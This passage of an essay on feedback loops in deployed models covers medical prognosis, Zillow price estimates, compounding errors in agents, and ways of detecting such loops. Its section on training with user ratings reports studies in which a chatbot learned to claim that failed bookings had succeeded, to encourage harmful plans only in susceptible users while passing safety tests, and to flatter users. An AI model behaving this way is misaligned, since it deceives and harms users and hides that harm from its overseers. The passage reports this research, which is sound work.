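In every row, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, and the AUC rises only if the groups' outcomes move further apart. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients likely to do well, only the patients likely to do badly lose treatment, so if the AUC rises, they must be doing worse.

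To see whether this requires unusual treatments, the researchers calculated results for many combinations of risk and treatment effect, without patient data. Some models were harmful and had a rising AUC even when the treatment helped on average and its effects were moderate. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, as in the radiotherapy figures.

Doctors withhold treatment based on such predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably won't help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough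 to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

The hospital loses this information even when its decision doesn't change whether the patient survives. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates *transformative* prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from *operative* ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from two patients who were predicted to die, only one of whom would have survived with treatment. Both die, so both predictions look correct, and no one can tell from the records which death was avoidable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises the concern that a system learning from the results of its own decisions would make this problem worse.

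### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A *self-defeating* prediction fails because someone acted on it, and in medicine that is often the reason for making the prediction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks when nobody gets preventive treatment. A model that identifies the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. If doctors treat the high-risk patients and only 15 of them have heart attacks, total heart attacks fall from 50 to 25, and the AUC falls to 0.56. If the treatment worked better and only 5 had heart attacks, the AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

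A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might switch it off, and heart attacks could rise again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a fall in performance may need closer examination for this reason, and they mention a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. They also say that the US and European medicines regulators' monitoring plans focus mostly on predictive performance.

Retraining can also undo the benefit. A new model fitted to the treated patients would put the high-risk group's chance of a heart attack at 15%. If doctors treat only patients above 20%, they stop treating this group, its risk returns to 40%, and the next model puts the group above the threshold again. Many models have a version of this problem from the start. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) reports that most prediction models are built from data that include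 patients who had already received the treatment in question.

### Models that stay calibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 40% of the patients with a predicted survival chance of 40% do survive. The second theorem concerns a model that was calibrated on the old data. For patients of type $x$, let $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ be the outcome rates before and after deployment, $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_1(x)$ the shares who get treatment, and $\tau(x)$ the effect of treatment on the outcome rate. Then

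$$r_1(x) - r_0(x) = \big(\pi_1(x) - \pi_0(x)\big)\,\tau(x).$$

If a model is calibrated before deployment, its prediction equals $r_0(x)$. It stays calibrated after deployment only if $r_1(x) = r_0(x)$, which means that either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed any group's outcomes.

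A calibration check would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model predicts 20%, doctors keep withholding treatment, and 20% survive. The new model is calibrated and performatively stable, and the avoidable deaths no longer show up as errors.

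A model calibrated at both times can still be useful for treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless, but their theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had treated only fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained calibrated. Yet 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them, which was the hospital's aim.

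### Limits of the medical results

The theorems cover one yes-or-no feature, one yes-or-no treatment and an earlier policy that treated everyone the same. Real models use many features, and doctors have usually treated some patients and not others. That earlier mix of treatment matters for the table of benefit and harm. Suppose doctors used to treat half of each group and now treat everyone likely to do well and no one likely to do badly. If treatment adds 10 percentage points to survival in the first group and 20 in the second, the first gains 5 points and the second loses 10. If the effects are swapped, the first gains 10 and the second loses 5. The survival gap between the groups widens in both cases, so the AUC rises, but with groups of equal size total survival falls in the first case and rises in the second.

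The results also assume that doctors follow the cut-off exactly and that nothing else changes the outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper test. For new models, they prefer a randomised comparison.

### How far house prices follow the Zestimate

The evidence from housing includes real reactions to a deployed model. Zillow publishes the *Zestimate*, an automated estimate of a home's value that is separate from Zillow Offers. Sellers and buyers can see the estimate before they agree on a price, and Zillow then uses sale prices to update its estimates.

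A high Zestimate often goes with a high price because both reflect a desirable home. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) uses Zillow's changes to its algorithm as a natural experiment to isolate the effect of the estimate itself. After some updates, Zillow recalculates its estimates for past dates. It first valued one Boston home at $122,000 on 1 January 2020, then raised its estimate for that same day to $148,000 after an update a month later. Anyone pricing the home in January had seen the lower figure.

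Malik and Manzoor used repeated snapshots of more than 750,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, taken between February 2019 and March 2020. They compared homes that were on sale while their estimate was too high, judged by the later revision, with similar homes whose estimate was too low. The displayed estimates were on average 7.1% too high in the first group and 7.1% too low in the second, a gap of 14.2%. Sale prices differed by 2.2%, or about 15% of that gap, so an extra $10,000 on the Zestimate added about $1,500 to the price. The price difference was about half of the gap for small, cheap homes and about a tenth for large ones. These figures rest on 2,414 sales and on the assumption that the revisions were unrelated to anything buyers could see but the researchers couldn't.

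They also measured how sale prices feed back into Zestimates. Zillow lists a few comparable recent sales for each home, and sometimes a new sale appeared on one home's list but not on that of a similar home nearby. When the average price on a list rose by 1%, the home's Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%.

### How an estimate could become overconfident

The rest of Malik and Manzoor's argument is a mathematical model. Nobody can observe a home's true value, so Zillow measures its error by comparing the Zestimate with the sale price. If people give the estimate a weight of $\alpha$ and their own judgement a weight of $1-\alpha$, the sale price moves towards the estimate, and the gap between the two shrinks by a fraction $\alpha$. At the measured weight of 15%, errors would look about 15% smaller than if Zillow had kept the estimate secret.

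In the model, people choose the weight by comparing the estimate's reported error $\hat\sigma$ with the error $\sigma_e$ in their own valuations:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \hat\sigma^2}.$$

A smaller reported error makes people rely on the estimate more, which makes the reported error even smaller. Malik and Manzoor give a hypothetical example with million-dollar homes, in which people's own valuations are off by $10,000 and the estimate is off by $20,000 before anyone sees it. The table shows five rounds of that example, alongside a more accurate estimate that starts with an error of $15,000.

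| Round | Weight on estimate | Reported error | Weight on estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0% | $20,000 | 0% | $15,000 |
| 1 | 20% | $16,000 | 31% | $10,400 |
| 2 | 28% | $14,400 | 48% | $7,800 |
| 3 | 33% | $13,500 | 62% | $5,700 |
| 4 | 35% | $12,900 | 76% | $3,600 |
| 5 | 38% | $12,500 | 88% | $1,800 |
| Eventually | 50% | $10,000 | 100% | $0 |

With the less accurate estimate, the reported error ends up at $10,000, although Malik and Manzoor assume a true error of about $18,700. Even this outcome is unstable, because a weight slightly above 50% would keep rising to 100%. With the more accurate estimate, every home eventually sells for exactly its Zestimate, and sale prices no longer reveal anything about what buyers would otherwise have paid. By these formulas, this happens whenever the estimate's initial error is less than twice people's own, so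 an estimate can displace human judgement even when it is less accurate.

Malik and Manzoor also state that the estimate's true error grows as people rely on it, but this result comes from a sign error. In their starting formula, the true error falls slightly because sale prices become less noisy. A term they leave out as negligible could reverse this, but either effect would be small.

The data do not show the collapse the model predicts. Malik and Manzoor cite older surveys in which homeowners misjudged their home's value by 5% to 16%, while the Zestimate's average error in early 2021 was about 4.4%. Given these errors, the model predicts complete reliance, but measured reliance was 15%. Malik and Manzoor suggest that many people don't see the estimate or don't fully trust it, which would weaken the feedback loop. The model also assumes that users don't know about the feedback and that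 Zillow doesn't correct for it.

Zillow's June 2021 algorithm update provides one hint of real overconfidence. The price range displayed with each estimate widened from 22.7% to 24.7% on average, even though the estimates became more accurate. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that the widening does not confirm their explanation.

### Whether pricing errors last

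Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, also used Zillow's updates to study the same three cities, but concluded that errors fade. They found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by another 0.08%. The effect on asking prices is about seven times what Malik and Manzoor's figures imply for the same algorithm.

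Either figure still implies that errors shrink. By Malik and Manzoor's numbers, estimates that are all 1% too high in an area raise sale prices there by 0.15% and the next estimates by about 0.1%. Even if 73% of an error remained after each round, less than 5% would remain after ten rounds. In a simulation by Fu and colleagues, an average overestimate of 20% disappeared after about 60 weeks.

They then looked for the same pattern in real prices after the US declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Homes already on the market sold for unexpectedly high prices in some postcodes and unexpectedly low ones in others, but these differences faded within a few months. Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, object that this shock came from outside the feedback loop, so it may not show how the market handles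 the algorithm's own errors. In their simulations, errors in both directions push prices up, but only because a simulated home always sells for the higher of the Zestimate and the owner's valuation.

Reported accuracy can remain too high even as individual errors fade, because each new sale price is still drawn towards the latest estimate. Asking prices also inflate reported accuracy. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2022 Zillow gave its median error as 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. Zillow updates a home's estimate once it knows the asking price, so the lower figure partly reflects the seller's valuation, which an earlier Zillow estimate may have influenced.

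## Systems whose outputs become their next inputs and training data

Zillow's estimates feed back into its data only through sale prices, which also reflect buyers' and sellers' own judgement. Other systems' outputs affect their later inputs more directly. A program that steers a car determines what its camera records next, and a chatbot's reply becomes part of the text it uses to write the next one. An error can therefore lead to further errors within one task, without any retraining. Over months, the chatbot's replies, or users' ratings of them, can also become training data for later models.

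### Why errors compound

In *imitation learning*, a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed what happens when the program then does the task alone. Suppose that in the situations, or *states*, that the expert reached, the program chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the program's expected total penalty over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

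With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this limit is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only $T\varepsilon = 1$. The limit contains $T$ twice because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps.

For example, suppose a program learns to steer from a driver who never leaves the road. On the road it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and any mistake takes it off the road. It has no examples of driving on grass, so it gets every later step wrong too. The chance that it has left the road by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is

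$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

The expected number of wrong steps in a 10-step task is 0.53, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many. A test on the driver's own records would measure a 1% error rate for both task lengths, because those records contain no off-road states.

The result is better if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an expert who took over after any mistake could get back on course at an extra cost of at most $u$. Ross and colleagues show that the program's excess cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is 5 if $u$ is 5. But $\varepsilon$ now has to be the error rate in the states the program itself reaches, and the expert's records may contain few of those.

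### Expert answers for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a program on the expert's records.
2. Let the program do the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

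After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the programs has an error rate, on the states it reaches, close to the lowest that any single program of that type could achieve on all the states collected. DAgger therefore can't help much if the program is too simple to copy the expert in both familiar and unfamiliar states.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track that the kart could fall off. A controller trained only on a human player's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the controller had never seen how to get past one from close up.

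The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program used its guess at each letter to help read the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of each input was the image of the letter, which earlier guesses couldn't change.

DAgger retrains on data that the program's own actions produced, as the police did in the urn model. Retraining helps in DAgger because an expert supplies the right answer in every state the program reaches. The police records contained no answers for the areas that officers didn't visit.

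### Language models that reread their own mistakes

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of text full of errors may contain more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total.

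The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of inserted errors rose. The history was equally long in every version, so length can't explain the difference.

Larger models were better at handling a long history, but no better at handling errors in it. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as errors increased. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Most leading models now reason this way, so they may avoid this effect, but in longer tasks they have other reasons to rely on earlier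 work.

### Long conversations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models performed an average of 39% worse across six kinds of task when their instructions were revealed over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt an answer too early and then rely on that attempt, which is consistent with errors compounding over a conversation.

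The drop persists in newer models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, ran 414 tasks on eight models. Average accuracy was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% when simulated users revealed the same task step by step. The results for two of the stronger models varied greatly by kind of task:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
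|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Using software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |

Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on database queries but differed much more on other tasks, so something in the test itself may have limited their database scores.

These drops don't all come from models' own errors. When the simulated user suggested a change and then rejected it, average accuracy fell by another 8 points. In about 60% of the new failures, the answer contained content the user had suggested and then rejected. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points when the suggestion and its rejection were in the same message as the task, before the model had written anything. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that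 the main cause is a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not a lack of ability.

If errors compounded, accuracy should keep falling as a conversation continues. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on users' opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. For every model tested, most of the loss came at the first follow-up, but *ToolTurns* warns that its scoring may have hidden evidence the models were reusing. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 to 59.0 by the second follow-up, but follow-up questions may be harder. When *MIRAGE* (2026) varied how much conversation came before a question, GPT-5 stayed nearly stable, while open models got worse.

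Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles DAgger. A "student" model writes its final answer after a full conversation, while a "teacher", which is a frozen copy of the same model, sees the complete task in one message. At each point in the student's answer, training pushes its choice of the next word fragment towards the one the teacher would make given the same text so far. The method raised average accuracy across four smaller models from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. After rejected suggestions, however, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

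### Long agent tasks

Agents depend more on their own earlier work, because they change the files and programs they later use. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. Human annotators marked where each run first went wrong, and most runs had a label for every step.

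| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. But errors would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others. If agents got half of the steps wrong in 7% of runs and 1% of steps wrong in the rest, and no error caused another, a step would be wrong about 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one. These rates almost exactly match those for software engineering.

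Other evidence makes it likely that errors do spread. Language models that read the full runs classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third, and traced the rest to earlier mistakes. Two of these models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new. Errors inherited from earlier turns were also the largest category of long-task error in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis. The agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong intermediate result. This may help explain why 84% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' data ended on a step that looked correct.

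Recovery seems to depend on the feedback that agents get during a task. Software engineering agents failed to catch the first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they usually solved the task because failing tests and error messages revealed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but had less help checking their fixes. In the terms of Ross and colleagues' analysis, good feedback lowers $u$, the harm done by a mistake.

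*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption that errors compound independently at every step a useful starting point, not an established law. Under that assumption, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. The survey finds that real runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

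Models are completing longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest measurements from METR, a non-profit that compares AI agents with people on tasks of different lengths. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) says METR attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from errors. Agents can recover from errors more easily when a computer can check their work, but such tasks are also easier to train on.

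### Learners that can change their users

Across training rounds, a system's outputs can change the people who supply its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news site that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its readers better, but also by making their interests more uniform or driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

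Such a shift isn't necessarily bad. A collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Changing readers to make them predictable is different, because the site's owners wanted better predictions about the readers they had. The performative optimum also favours predictable outcomes, but Krueger and colleagues ask whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

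They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it. To tell the two apart, they built two simple tests. In the first, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the first number easier to predict in the next round.

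The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, which its designers didn't intend.

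Learners passed both tests under ordinary training. Many failed after the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The measure of success stayed the same. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well and the method copies it. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

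Copying isn't the only cause. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included rewards that the previous move had earned.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where recommending a topic increased readers' interest in it, and readers returned more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The readership usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training changed the readers too, so the simulation shows that population-based training can strengthen such a loop, but not that it is needed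 to start one.

The remedy tested was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. Swapping reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both simple tests, though small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work on the simulated news site, where every recommendation changed the users, because removing an incentive doesn't stop a learner from changing users by accident.

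### Language models trained on user ratings

Chatbot companies can collect ratings from their users almost for free and train on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this process with Llama-3-8B, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, and the researchers then trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

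Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad news low ratings. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement.

In another version of the therapy setting, only the most susceptible 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. Training taught the model to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original, presumably because the tests included no such users.

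The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on some safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful.** This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

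The simulation contains a loop because each model's replies determine which ratings the next model learns from. But the simulated users followed the same rules in every round, and the share of susceptible users stayed fixed. The ratings were flawed from the start, and repeated training exploited the flaw more fully. The simulation doesn't test for auto-induced distributional shift, which here would mean the chatbot making more of its users susceptible.

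In 2025, OpenAI trained a deployed model, GPT-4o, on ratings from real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April update that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

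The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

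Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to distort the model. It completed the launch on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

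The sycophantic update seems to have resulted from a bad combination of training signals rather than a closed loop. Users' ratings influenced that update, and their approval helped get it released, but OpenAI doesn't describe any later model that learned from ratings of the sycophantic one. Withdrawing the update interrupted any loop that might have formed.

### Text written by earlier models

A model's outputs can also become training data without anyone rating them, because people publish them online. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models degrade when each generation trains on text from the one before. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and eventually the output becomes nonsense, a process the researchers call *model collapse*. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse happens when each generation's text replaces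 the earlier data. When they kept the original data and added the new text to it, their models didn't collapse.

A simple calculation shows how much keeping the old data limits error. Suppose each "model" is the average of its training data, and the first trains on 100 real data points with a standard deviation of 1. Each model then generates 100 new points around its average, with the same standard deviation. The first average typically differs from the true average by about 0.1. If every model trains only on its predecessor's points, each round adds a new random error of the same size, and the typical error of the hundredth model is 1. If the data accumulate instead, the error added in round $i$ is divided by $i$, because the new points make up only $1/i$ of the total. The typical error then stays below 0.13 however many rounds follow.

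Collapse is therefore a real risk for a developer who discards the original data, but training on some model-written text doesn't make it inevitable. Keeping old text doesn't solve every problem, because that text contains nothing about later events, and a model's habits can still carry over to its successors even without collapse.

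## Detecting the loop

Accuracy can rise because people act on a model's predictions, so an operator that tracks only accuracy may miss a feedback loop or mistake it for progress. The operator needs separate evidence on where people use the model, why that has changed and whether the recorded outcomes are still correct.

### Whether use has moved towards failures

To apply the covariance identity, an operator has to estimate a density ratio and an error rate for each kind of input. Density ratios are easy to estimate because the operator only has to count the inputs of each kind in testing and in use, without knowing the correct answers.

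When inputs don't fall into obvious kinds, the operator can train a classifier to tell test cases from live ones, using equal numbers of both. If the classifier gives a case a probability $c$ of being live, the estimated density ratio is $c/(1-c)$. A probability of 0.8 means that such cases are about four times as common in use as in the test data. If $c$ is close to 1, the test data contain almost nothing similar, so the test error rate gives no information about such cases.

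Measuring error rates takes more work, because somebody has to check the model's answers. Suppose a failure region gets 1% of traffic, and the model is wrong on 20% of cases there and 3% elsewhere. A uniform sample of 1,000 live cases contains about ten from the region. The standard error of an error rate $e$ measured on $n$ cases is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, which is almost 13 percentage points for those ten cases, so the estimate could easily come out at 0% or 40%.

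In *stratified* sampling, the operator decides in advance how many cases to label from each kind of input:

| | 1,000 cases at random | 200 from the region, 800 from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the region | about 10 | 200 |
| Standard error, region | 12.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, all traffic | 0.55 points | 0.60 points |

The stratified sample measures the region far better and the overall rate almost as well. But to get the overall error rate, the operator has to weight each part by its share of traffic, which gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 3% ≈ 3.2%. A simple average over the 1,000 labelled cases would give 6.4%.

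Measuring shares and error rates separately also makes small shifts visible. If the region's share of traffic doubles to 2%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.17 percentage points. To detect that rise at two standard errors, the operator would need to label about 87,000 uniformly sampled cases from each period, whereas measuring the region's share requires no labels.

Stratified sampling works only for regions that somebody has already identified, so some of the labelling budget should go to uniform samples. These can reveal new failures but may miss rare ones. If a type of failure doesn't appear in 1,000 random cases, it could still affect up to about 0.3% of traffic.

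### Whether the model caused the change

In a *randomised holdout*, an operator shields some randomly chosen cases from the model's influence and compares them with the rest. Suppose a hospital's model flags 10,000 patients as likely to be readmitted, and the hospital offers follow-up care to all but a random 1,000. If 20% of the holdout group are readmitted and 15% of the others are, the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The holdout group also shows whether the model was right about what would happen without follow-up.

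The holdout group's records can also be used for retraining, because the model hasn't influenced them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that using a holdout group raises an ethical problem. In the example, about 50 people in the group return to hospital when follow-up care would have prevented it.

A holdout is valid only if staff follow the random assignment and the model doesn't affect the holdout group indirectly. Indirect effects are hard to prevent in a market. If Zillow hid its estimates for a random tenth of homes, buyers could still judge those homes by neighbouring ones whose prices the published estimates had influenced. The comparison would then understate the estimates' effect. Holding out whole towns would reduce this problem, but there are far fewer towns than homes, so the result would be less precise.

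Randomising patients within a hospital also can't show whether the model attracts harder cases, because the patients have already arrived. To find out, the model's owner could use a *staggered release*, launching the model at different clinics on different dates. Suppose difficult cases rise from 10% to 18% of the total at the first clinics to get the model, and from 10% to 13% at those still waiting. The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. This assumes the two sets of clinics would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the owner chose the launch order at random than if the keenest clinics went first. The comparison also ends when the last clinic gets the model, perhaps before a slow loop has developed.

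A change of model version can serve as a natural experiment, as Zillow's updates did for researchers studying the Zestimate. This works only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time and the developer did not time the update in response to the trend under study. Even then, the comparison measures only the effect of replacing one version with another, so it would miss a loop that both versions share.

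These conditions are hard to meet for a product that changes constantly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest differences were between models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployment, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, a change with another cause could look like an effect of a new version.

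### Tests that randomise predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an organisation can run before it has a model. The organisation randomly gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1, waits for the outcomes and checks whether they differ between the two groups. The predictions have to be random because a real model gives high-risk predictions to high-risk people, whose outcomes would differ even if nobody saw the predictions.

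If the outcome occurs at rate $a_0$ after a prediction of 0 and $a_1$ after a prediction of 1, the researchers estimate that each group needs

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(a_0+a_1) - (a_0+a_1)^2}{2(a_0-a_1)^2}$$

cases for a result at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 20% and 30%, that is 144 cases per group. For 20% and 21%, it is about 12,500. These numbers are too low for a reliable test. The formula sets the expected result exactly at the significance threshold, so chance will push about half of all tests below it. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group has to be about twice as large.

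Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset collected to study this kind of feedback, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of a page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, and the test detected it in 9% of random samples of 10,000 from the men's data and 52% of samples of 100,000. These results show how much data the test needs to detect weak effects, but not how strongly predictions affect people, because an item's position isn't a forecast.

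The test can also miss a strong effect, because it compares averages. If a high-risk prediction leads doctors to help half of the patients and give up on the other half, the two effects may cancel out. A significant difference is evidence that predictions affect outcomes, but the lack of one doesn't show that they have no effect. People may also respond differently to random predictions than to those of a model they trust. Few hospitals or lenders could justify giving people random predictions about their health or credit.

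An earlier method, from Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues' *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), detects whether predictions change which cases arrive. It divides the range of one input variable into blocks. The system predicts 1 for every case in some blocks and 0 for every case in the others, and swaps the predictions after a fixed number of cases. If predictions attract or repel cases, the mix of cases should change in step with the swaps. Changes with other causes would not be expected to follow that schedule.

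The researchers tested the method on simulated feedback, partly using real loan and water-quality records. It detected all but the weakest feedback in those records almost every time. In data with no feedback, it raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the significance level was 1%. It also failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent.

In the same simulations, a standard monitor for rising error never detected the feedback, because the feedback didn't raise the error rate. A standard monitor for changes in the data usually detected it but couldn't distinguish it from changes with outside causes. The checkerboard method became less effective when a real model handled some of the cases, because that model soon stabilized the data. Once the loop settles, there is no further change to detect, so an operator has to run the test early or disturb the system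 by deliberately giving some people wrong predictions.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of calculating confidence intervals for a model when its predictions influence the data.

### Whether the records still track the world

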